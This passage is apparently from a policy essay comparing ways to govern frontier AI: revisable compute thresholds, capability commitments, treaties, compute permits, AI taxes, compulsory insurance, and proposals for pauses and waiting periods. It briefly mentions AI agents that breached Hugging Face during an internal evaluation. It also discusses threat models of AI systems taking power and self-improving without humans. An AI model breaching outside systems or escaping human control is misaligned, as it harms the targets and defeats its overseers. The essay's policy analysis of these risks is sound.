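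Those rates are now somewhat low. The value of 3 for s comes from an older group of estimates, roughly 3 to 4 a year, collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for the fall in required compute, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The table applies these rates to a threshold of 10^26 over three years.

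| Annual rates | To follow the frontier | To follow the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: g = 4, s = 3 | 64 times higher: 6.4 × 10^27 | 27 times lower: 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, central: g = 5, s = 10 | 125 times higher: 1.25 × 10^28 | 1,000 times lower: 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, low end: g = 4, s = 2 | 64 times higher: 6.4 × 10^27 | 8 times lower: 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, high end: g = 6, s = 50 | 216 times higher: 2.2 × 10^28 | 125,000 times lower: 8 × 10^20 |

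On the central estimates, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 125,000 after three years. The lower one has reached 10^23, the level at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose. At least 324 models had probably passed that level by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and no regulator will supervise all of them as if they were frontier systems.

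A regulator that kept a fixed compute threshold would have more models to oversee each year. Epoch AI's median projection has about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Models just below the threshold would also gain abilities that once required far more compute.

The figure for s is much less certain than the one for g. The Epoch AI estimate describes its own evidence as shoddy and notes that some efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, in which case a small developer would not get the full thousandfold saving. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a faster fall, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. The growth of frontier compute could also slow after 2027, when Epoch AI expects training runs to become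 too long to be worth extending. A formula written into law today could be badly wrong by 2029, so it would need a review date too.

A legislature therefore has to choose what the threshold is for. The threshold should rise if the aim is to watch the companies most likely to run into new dangers first, and fall if the aim is to control who has an ability already known to be dangerous. In the second case, compute soon becomes an impractical way to find the models. California has chosen the first aim, since its department must keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier". The EU's wording is mixed. "State of the art" suggests a higher threshold, but the article's examples of relevant developments include more efficient hardware and algorithmic improvements, and the latter are a reason to lower it.

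### Commitments tied to a capability

Some proposals tie a developer's obligations to what its model can do. A developer or regulator names a capability in advance, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and chooses a test for it. It also decides which safeguards a model that reaches the stated level must have before anyone trains it further or releases it. If the developer can't provide those safeguards, work on the model stops.

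A commitment tied to a model's abilities does not go out of date when training gets cheaper, but it needs a margin for improvement between tests. Epoch AI's general index of capability has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in 2024. If, for illustration, danger began at a certain score on that index and developers tested every six months, the trigger would have to be at least seven points below that score. Other models had been gaining six points a year, which would have required a margin of only three. The margin therefore needs revising when the pace of improvement changes, even if the ability named in the commitment stays the same.

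Test results can also be ambiguous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. A developer whose model passes will make the same argument. The commitment should therefore settle beforehand whether the developer must prove the model safe or the regulator must prove it dangerous. Otherwise, they will be arguing about this when the product is finished and waiting for release.

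A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment, which is a reason to put at least part of it into law. In 2025 a California Assembly committee amended a draft of SB 53 so that developers would have to state their capability thresholds, disclose when a model crossed one and document their response. These requirements would make it harder for a company to weaken its commitment unnoticed, but the company would still choose the thresholds.

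### A treaty with later protocols

Governments can build revision into a treaty by agreeing on the aim first and the details later. In a framework convention, such as the UN climate convention, states accept a general objective and create a conference that meets regularly. They then negotiate protocols with more specific duties. An AI convention might begin with a shared duty to supervise dangerous training runs, then add one protocol that sets a compute threshold and another on audits.

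The details would be hard to agree on at the outset. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold spread. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the thresholds. One draft treaty would have its members meet at least once a year to review the number, while two other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months.

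The weakness of a framework convention is that a state can join it and then decline to ratify an inconvenient protocol. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice to list the planned protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating them. This may start the negotiations, but it cannot make states sign the protocols.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that avoids repeated ratification by letting a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the threshold. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that its development paused. The institutes could act quickly, but governments would have to give up their veto over the threshold that determines which of their companies face scrutiny. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty needs the United States and China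 to be effective, and those two governments have the most to lose by agreeing.

### An early-warning system modelled on bank supervision

The most detailed recent design is modeled on banking regulation. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the international agreement Basel III required banks to hold more capital as they took more risk, with an extra buffer when lending across the economy grew too fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an equivalent for AI models that developers use inside their own companies.

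The proposal has two layers. In the first, company testers and outside researchers report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government clearinghouse. Its staff sort the reports by severity and pass them to a specialist group, such as one for cyberattacks, that already has a plan for responding.

The second layer sets safeguards according to three scores. One of them, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.1, scores 4 × 10^25. If the company connects the model to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold to 2 × 10^26, even though the training compute, which a compute threshold is based on, stays the same.

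Another score counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta provisionally counts 1,000 hours by fully independent testers as 200 if they can only query the model, and as 1,000 if they have full access to its weights. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Models with worse scores would need tighter network isolation, more audits or slower deployment.

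Requirements would normally depend on results averaged over weeks to a few quarters, so a developer could not escape them with one well-timed result. But if a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold announced in advance, its controls would tighten at once. Regulators would also track how fast capabilities were rising across the industry, tightening requirements for everyone during a surge and relaxing them when progress slowed. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

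Officials would have to respond publicly to the industry-wide index and give their reasons, but they would not have to follow it. Mehta calls this "guided discretion". It is a good answer to the problem Kolt and colleagues identified, because it avoids a rigid list of triggers without letting officials silently ignore the evidence. A legislature could adopt guided discretion for an ordinary compute threshold without the rest of the scheme.

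The scores themselves are less convincing. Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. If the leading system became twice as autonomous, every other model's autonomy score would halve, even though those models were no safer. Mehta regards this as an advantage, and it would help a regulator who wants to follow the frontier, but it would also make a known danger appear to shrink as the industry moved on. Developers would also try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, much as banks have chosen favourable assumptions when calculating their own risk. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit this, but nobody has yet tested the system. Mehta also concedes that AI has no balance sheet to audit and no central bank to step in when the buffers fail.

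### Whether changeable rules deter investment and invite lobbying

Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. McCray and colleagues suspect this is why regulated firms rarely campaign for scheduled reviews, and Reuel and Undheim list regulatory uncertainty among the risks of their own approach. The concern is reasonable, because Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build. A developer that starts one today would go through two annual reviews before using it.

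A rule can change even if it has no review procedure. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act two years after its adoption. Investors can plan more easily for a review with a known date and a published indicator than for either of these changes.

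Regulators can reduce the uncertainty further by giving notice of changes and applying a new threshold only to training runs that begin after it takes effect. They could also limit how much a threshold can change in one review, though on Epoch AI's central estimates a limit of less than tenfold a year would be too tight for a threshold meant to track a given ability. Under today's laws, crossing a threshold mostly brings duties to test, document and report, which cost little compared with a data centre. The objection would be much stronger if crossing a threshold barred a company from training the model.

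Lobbying is a harder objection to answer. Every review gives companies another chance to press their case, and McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups fear being outspent each time. Keeping the scientific assessment separate from the decision helps, as would Mehta's proposals to disclose private meetings and make officials wait before taking jobs at AI companies, but developers would still hold much of the evidence.

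The default that applies when officials miss a review deadline probably matters more. If the old threshold stays in force, a company that benefits from it only has to cause delay, which it can do by asking for another study. If a stricter threshold takes effect instead, the company has to persuade officials to make a decision and defend it in public. A right to sue over missed reviews would also help. The EPA began several of its air quality reviews only after lawsuits and court orders.

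A stricter default could also impose needless restrictions if an indicator was bad, and these would last until somebody corrected it. Mehta wants the legislature to reauthorise the early-warning system periodically, so that a future government cannot turn it into a tool for surveillance or coercion without a fresh vote. That is a sensible protection against abuse, but an expiry date creates the opposite incentive to a stricter default, because the system's opponents could end it by blocking the vote.

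## The case for permits, taxes and insurance

Once a developer complies with a rule, it has little financial reason to be safer until officials tighten the rule. Advocates of market-based mechanisms want every reduction in risk to save the developer money, whether or not a rule requires it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article by Christoph, says that hundreds of companies have signed voluntary safety commitments but still largely decide for themselves how much to spend on safety. A developer that spends heavily has higher costs than its competitors, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

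Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could make producers take such costs into account, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies his argument to AI. When a company releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, for example, it earns the revenue while the victims pay for the damage and stronger defences. Faivre and Cen think catastrophic risk works in much the same way, because developers gain from building more powerful models while everyone shares the danger.

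Prices can also make safety cheaper, as they did for the factories trading pollution permits. Suppose a developer could protect its model weights from theft equally well by restricting which staff can access them, for $10 million, or by moving them to a more secure data centre, for $80 million. A rule requiring the secure data centre would cost this developer an extra $70 million. Another developer, whose researchers need constant access to the weights, might find the data centre cheaper. If both have to pay for whatever risk remains, each has a reason to choose the precaution that is cheapest for it.

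### Permits that depend on safeguards

Christoph proposes a cap-and-trade scheme for training compute. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and caps the compute available for them in a given period. Developers need permits for those runs and can trade them. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk that people will misuse its models. Their findings set a multiplier, which determines how many permits the developer needs for each unit of compute:

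permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Suppose Developer A plans to use 6 units of compute and has a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 3 permits. Developer B plans to use 4 units, but its weaker safeguards give it a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 6 permits. If B improves its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.0, it needs only 4 permits and can sell the other 2 or avoid buying them. At $50 million a permit, the improvement is worth $100 million to B, so B will make the improvement if it costs less than that.

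The reward grows with the amount of compute B plans to use. At 40 units, the same improvement would free 20 permits, worth $1 billion. The reward also depends on the permit price. If the regulator issued too many permits and the price fell to $5 million, B would gain only $10 million from its original improvement and might not make it. The EU's carbon market had a similar price collapse before regulators tightened its cap.

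The scheme also does not cap compute, because the permits a developer needs depend on its multiplier. In the example, the regulator has issued 9 permits, which cover 10 units of compute. After B improves its safeguards, A can buy the 2 spare permits and use them for 4 more units, since its multiplier is 0.5. The two developers now use 14 units with the same 9 permits. If the multipliers are accurate, this is a good result because safer developers can do more training. But if the evaluators were too generous to A, and its multiplier should have been 1.0, the 14 units should have required 14 permits. A regulator that wanted a firm limit on compute would need to set one separately.

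Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm. Developers might also split a large training run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring system to spy on private research. The scheme would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to avoid watching every run in real time. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, which would give those countries more of a stake in the system.

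Christoph argues that, despite these difficulties, imperfect pricing still works better than no pricing, and that bank regulators already use risk weights that have the same problems. This is too optimistic if the multipliers are badly wrong. A developer that could earn $100 million by improving its evaluation results would have a strong reason to do so by the cheapest means, including training its models for the tests. Christoph does want permits to operate alongside incident reporting and other rules. Regulators could also require a minimum set of safeguards from every developer and use the multiplier only to reward those that went further, so that a flawed evaluation would do less damage.

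### Capping compute for other reasons

Similar cap-and-trade schemes for AI can serve quite different purposes. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose one to cut emissions and help smaller companies and academics compete with the largest developers. It would cap the power companies use for inference (running a trained model to answer users). They exclude training because they think a cap on all computation would be harsh and would harm research.

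Their scheme gives allowances away, since they fear that companies would relocate if they had to buy them. Each company's allocation is:

A = O × B × C

Here O is the company's output, measured in operations. B is a benchmark for the power an efficient company needs per operation. C is an adjustment that the regulator can raise for companies that use clean energy, for example, or lower for those that broke the rules the previous year.

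A company that performs 100 units of computation, with a benchmark of 1 and an adjustment of 1, receives 100 allowances. If its equipment and software are efficient enough to need only 0.8 allowances per unit, it uses 80 and sells 20. If it needs 1.25 per unit, it uses 125 and has to buy 25. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will sell their spare allowances to large, inefficient ones and use the money to grow.

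They also give a short proof that such a scheme reduces computation. In their model, a company's losses from poor performance fall as 1/x^k when it uses x units of computation, and each unit costs a. The company does best by choosing x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If it can buy or sell the right to perform one unit for a price b, each unit it performs effectively costs a + b, because it could have sold that right instead. It then does best by choosing x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the company reduces its computation from 10 units to 5.

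However, the proof treats each company's allocation as fixed, when under the formula it depends on how much computation the company performs. If the regulator bases the allocation on a rolling average of recent years, a company that performs more operations now gets more allowances later. For a company exactly at the benchmark, the later allowances would eventually replace the ones it used. The scheme would still reward companies for using less power per operation but would do much less to discourage them from performing more operations.

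It would also do little about catastrophic risk. An efficient model that helped people make weapons would earn its developer spare allowances, just as an efficient translation model would. As evidence that scarce compute leads to efficiency, Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the performance of leading models at a fraction of the cost after US export controls limited its access to chips. This should worry a safety regulator, because putting a price on compute encourages developers to find methods that need less of it, and those methods bring dangerous abilities within reach of more people. Christoph's permits could have the same effect.

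The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A and published in July 2026, describes a far larger scheme. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

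Plan A caps the production of computing hardware and robots. In the scenario, the United States is allowed to have 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in 2032. Companies want more, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The caps are meant to limit economic growth to about one doubling a year, still far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

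One reason for the limit is the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and China might start an arms race to prevent that. Kokotajlo also points out that if the agreement broke down, countries with 10 or 100 times as much compute as before could race to superintelligence much faster, so Plan A would also have them destroy the data centres built since the deal.

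A permit under Plan A costs the same regardless of how careful the buyer is. The permits allocate scarce chips and robots, while safety depends on a ceiling on AI capabilities that both governments raise together, and on mutual inspection of data centres. The plan also tries to slow the discovery of more efficient methods, according to a reply in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. Another commenter would restrict the supply of compute much more tightly and accept that methods will keep improving, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

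The permits also raise money. In the scenario, where only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys ways to share income once AI can do nearly all work, including compute and robot permits. It finds that policies that spread the income from capital, including compute and robots, are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently. That supports the dividend, but the analysis assumes AI that is already aligned with human interests, so it offers no evidence that the permits would make AI safer.

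### What a tax on AI could do

A tax can give developers the same incentive as a permit. If the government charged $50 million for each risk-weighted unit in the earlier example, A would owe $150 million and B would owe $300 million. B would still save $100 million by lowering its multiplier to 1.0. The government would set the price directly and would not have to set up a market, but it would not know how much training would go ahead. A permit scheme fixes that quantity but leaves the price uncertain.

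Faivre and Cen's July 2026 survey describes three purposes for AI taxes: discouraging a harmful activity, moving money from people who gain from AI to people who lose from it, and paying for oversight. The purpose should determine what the government taxes. For example, a tax on the electricity that data centres use encourages them to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to make their demand more predictable.

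| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or other AI services sold to customers | Use of commercial models, but little of the training behind them | Develop models in-house |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Training and use on rented machines | Build its own data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Everything the data centre does, including training and internal use | Move the computing to a place with lower taxes |
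| Profits above a set level | The largest gains, whatever produced them | Report the profits in a country with lower taxes |

None of these taxes falls when a developer adds safeguards, and some would rise. A developer that uses a second model to watch the first for dangerous behaviour needs more computing and electricity, so it would pay more under a tax on either than a competitor that did no monitoring.

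As one possible correction, Faivre and Cen suggest reducing the tax for developers whose models do well on safety benchmarks. This is similar to Christoph's multiplier and has the same weakness. Developers may learn to pass the benchmarks without reducing the underlying risk, so the regulator would have to keep changing the tests.

A tax meant to correct behaviour should ideally equal the harm that one more unit of the activity causes. Faivre and Cen consider the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risks inherently speculative, so nobody can calculate that figure with confidence for them. They suggest taxing the unusually high profits of the largest developers instead. But a developer that halved its catastrophic risk without changing its profits would owe the same amount. Such a tax could fund other measures but would not itself give developers a financial reason to reduce that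 risk.

The strongest case for taxing frontier developers now is therefore that it would fund oversight. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. A levy of 0.1% on one developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, twice the centre's maximum. American tobacco companies already pay fees that help fund their regulation. Legislators can spend the money on something else, though, unless the law reserves it for oversight.

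Taxes have practical advantages too. Tax authorities already collect money from companies and audit them, and every company already files returns. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. A tax on electricity or profits also doesn't need a legal definition of AI, which companies could evade by relabelling their products.

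Opponents object that a company may treat a tax as permission to cause harm. Faivre and Cen take this objection seriously where the harm is irreversible, and one of their examples is unsafe AI development. They also think it may be wrong in principle to put a price on some harms, such as discrimination. A developer shouldn't be able to pay for the right to release a model that it knows would help people make biological weapons. A tax is better suited to the risk that remains after a developer has met binding minimum standards.

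The taxes that American politicians have taken up so far respond to higher electricity bills and the concentration of AI's profits, and a developer could not reduce what it owed by making its models safer. Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, financed by technology companies, for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs.

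The same is true of the token tax in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). This is a surcharge on the use of AI models that the seller would collect at the point of sale. Irwin, Wu and Barez favour it because it would raise money in the country where people use AI, even if the computers are elsewhere, and their main concerns are lost tax revenue and falling living standards. As a safety measure, it would have a large gap because it would apply only to sales. OpenAI would have owed no tax on the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026, since they were running in an internal evaluation and OpenAI was not selling their output.

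### Why liability alone deters too little

Courts already put a price on harm by ordering companies to compensate victims. If a developer had to pay for all the damage it caused, it would have a reason to take every precaution worth taking. But it cannot pay more than it has, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any company is worth.

Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one in a thousand. It is worth a thousandth of that loss, or $1 billion, to society. A developer with only $100 billion to lose is judgment-proof, meaning it would go bankrupt before it had paid for the whole loss, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to it. If the precaution costs $300 million, a developer that cares only about its finances will refuse it, even though society would gain a net $700 million.

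The same developer has enough reason to prevent smaller losses. A precaution that cuts the chance of a $50 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth $50 million both to society and to the developer, assuming victims can prove their case in court. A precaution is worth less to the developer than to society only when the possible loss exceeds what the company could pay.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives other reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, and when one company pays for safety research, its competitors share some of the benefits. They may also expect the government to rescue them. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A serious accident at one developer would also damage the reputation of all the others, but that developer has little reason to take this harm into account.

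Trout also distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying an unreliable product, so the company loses sales even if nobody sues. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital, patients who have never used the model can't put the same pressure on the company. Trout therefore thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

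### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can increase the amount of money at stake. Suppose the law required the developer with $100 billion to carry another $500 billion of cover, which would pay first. The precaution against the $1 trillion loss would reduce the insurer's expected costs by $500 million. If the insurer passed all of that saving on through a lower premium, the precaution would be worth $600 million to the developer, including the $100 million from protecting its own assets, so the developer would be willing to spend the $300 million. It is less clear whether insurers could provide so much cover, or calculate the right discount for a disaster that has never happened.

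Insurance can also make companies more careless, a problem known as moral hazard. If the developer pays a flat premium and its insurer covers all of a $50 billion loss, the precaution that was worth $50 million to the developer is now worth nothing to it. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect.

Insurers can encourage AI companies to be safer by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, charging riskier companies more and refusing to cover those that lack certain safeguards. They can also inspect a company during the policy, pay for safety research and lobby the government for stricter rules. Insurers lose money when a client's model causes harm, so they have a financial reason to do these things that an ordinary auditor lacks.

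Insurers have a mixed record, as Trout acknowledges. Some have enforced safety codes and spread better practices. Others have charged too little to win customers, settled for box-ticking or even encouraged policyholders to hide information that might create liability. A law that only required every AI company to buy insurance could produce more of these failures.

Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate over a broad one with low limits and few conditions. It would apply to catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude, but not to routine losses. This fits the examples above, since a large developer already has enough at stake in a $50 billion loss and insurance could only weaken its incentive to avoid one. The law would encourage the few leading developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders.

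A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, and it could learn from problems at every leading developer. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the insurer to be strict with them. Trout would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover. A developer with a captive would pay premiums to itself, and no outsider would check its safeguards.

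Liability law would need to change as well. Trout finds that insurance works best when victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, or when the law makes one party responsible for the whole loss. The insurer then knows more clearly what it must cover and can concentrate on preventing accidents instead of preparing a defence.

The obvious objection to a mutual is that it would give the leading developers power over newcomers. A new company that needed insurance before it could train a frontier model would have to apply to an insurer owned by its competitors. Those competitors could demand safeguards that only a large company could afford or charge the newcomer an excessive premium. A regulator would need to supervise the insurer's terms and hear appeals from companies the insurer rejected.

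Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although Trout states that the company did not fund the research. That interest is a reason to check the argument carefully. However, the mandate Trout recommends would cover only a few developers and would probably create less business for ordinary insurers than the broad mandate Trout rejects.

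Bornstein and Bedi suggest a simpler alternative, in which a developer would pay a deposit to a public body and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. A bankrupt developer could not escape paying, since the public body would already have the money. But a $5 billion deposit would add only $5 million to the value of a precaution that cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The deposit would work better against common incidents. A precaution that cut the chance of losing it by ten percentage points would be worth $500 million to the developer.

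### Private regulators that compete

Another group of proposals would create a market for regulation itself. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private companies to achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper or more effective methods, and the government would oversee them.

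For example, a government might set a target that outside testers can get dangerous biological instructions from a model in no more than one in 10,000 attempts. One private regulator might make its clients filter the model's answers, while another might make them remove certain texts from the training data. Developers would choose their regulator, and a regulator whose clients kept missing the target would lose its licence. Government could then benefit from specialists it might struggle to hire, and would not have to rewrite the law each time methods improved.

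As Bornstein and Bedi summarise Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, leading developers could choose to follow the safety or security standards of a private body under government oversight. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over the misuse of their products. The scheme could attract developers that fear unpredictable court cases, and it would give them a clear standard to meet.

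It would also remove an incentive that Trout wants to strengthen. In the earlier example, the developer with $100 billion to lose would gain $100 million from the precaution if it had no protection. With full protection, it would gain nothing from preventing a catastrophe caused by misuse, unless the private body required the precaution. The developer's incentive would then depend on how good that body's standards were. A narrower version could protect developers from ordinary claims while keeping them liable for catastrophes, or protect only those that also carry insurance.

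California lawmakers have considered a similar exchange. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed into law a framework for independent assessment and a registry of auditors, which could supply some of the assessors that such a market needs. The registry is a smaller step than either proposal because auditors check developers against standards written by others, while private regulators write their own.

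Competition may not improve those standards. A developer that can choose its regulator will be tempted to pick a cheap and lenient one, and a private regulator that depends on a handful of large clients cannot easily afford to lose any of them. Unlike an insurer, it does not have to pay when a client causes a disaster. The government can threaten to withdraw the regulator's licence, but it has to discover the leniency before a disaster, so it needs enough of its own inspectors to test the models that private regulators have approved.

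## The case for hard limits first and the case against new regimes

Incident reports, scheduled reviews and insurance premiums all improve with experience, as regulators change rules and insurers raise prices after something goes wrong. Some people think this is too slow for AI, because an early failure could be so severe that nobody could apply the lesson. They want governments to block dangerous work in advance. Others think new regimes would come too early, favour the largest companies or focus on the wrong problem.

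### Failures that nobody can correct

If each of ten generations of models had a 1% chance of causing a disaster from which humanity could not recover, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 10%. If smaller accidents taught developers enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total would fall to about 2%. But if the smaller accidents had different causes from the disaster, developers could fix every reported problem and the total would still be about 10%.

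In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect something like the second case. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered diseases and even wars, but not AI systems capable of permanently taking power from it. The hardest problems of alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend) may appear only in models that capable, in which case reports about weaker models would give little warning of them.

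They add that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the 10% figure summarises opinions and can't be checked against past cases of superintelligence. Still, a government could think the risk worth acting on without believing the full figure.

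In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 does not help much if the driver has no idea where the edge is, so the driver has to stop the car.

### A ban, a conditional treaty and a waiting period

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have exceeded the limit. People could keep using existing models.

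To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and allow clusters larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in monitored facilities. A small hidden cluster could break the rules only slowly. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

Better training methods would undermine the compute limit. Epoch AI estimates a tenfold gain each year, and at that rate a run of 10^24 FLOP could do in two years what takes 10^26 FLOP today. The coalition would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, but without it the limit might last only a few years.

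Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They add that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. They want the halt to last until researchers solve the critical alignment problems, which could take decades. Plan A's permits, by contrast, would let computing power keep growing.

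In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a less restrictive, conditional treaty. Companies could train models above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, information security and governance. AI safety institutes would be able to have a model's development paused.

The treaty's weakness is that the institutes might be unable to tell which models are dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Requiring developers to prove safety would therefore amount to a ban, while requiring the institutes to prove danger might mean they never stop anything.

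Amodei's plan of November 2026 is closer to existing law. Anthropic had supported state transparency laws, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, said that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law for frontier companies with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

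- Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at large banks.
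- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
- Regulators could stop a model that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but proposes no specific levels.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei says today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the auditor METR found in November that AI assistance had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving.

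Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects large benefits from the technology and believes companies can build it safely. OpenAI's leaders have gone further in one respect by seeking shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new level (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

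Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Häggström thinks is hopelessly inadequate. He allows for six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the legal proposal's 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to 18 months. The legal proposal is therefore much more serious than the company's experiment, but it still depends on people being able to find and fix the problems in that time.

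Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supports most of Dario Amodei's plan but doubts that it would be strict enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that a determined company could game risk reports, and that companies have not given the evaluators already inside them the full access they promised. The plan's power to block training therefore matters more, because a regulator with only a misleading report could do little.

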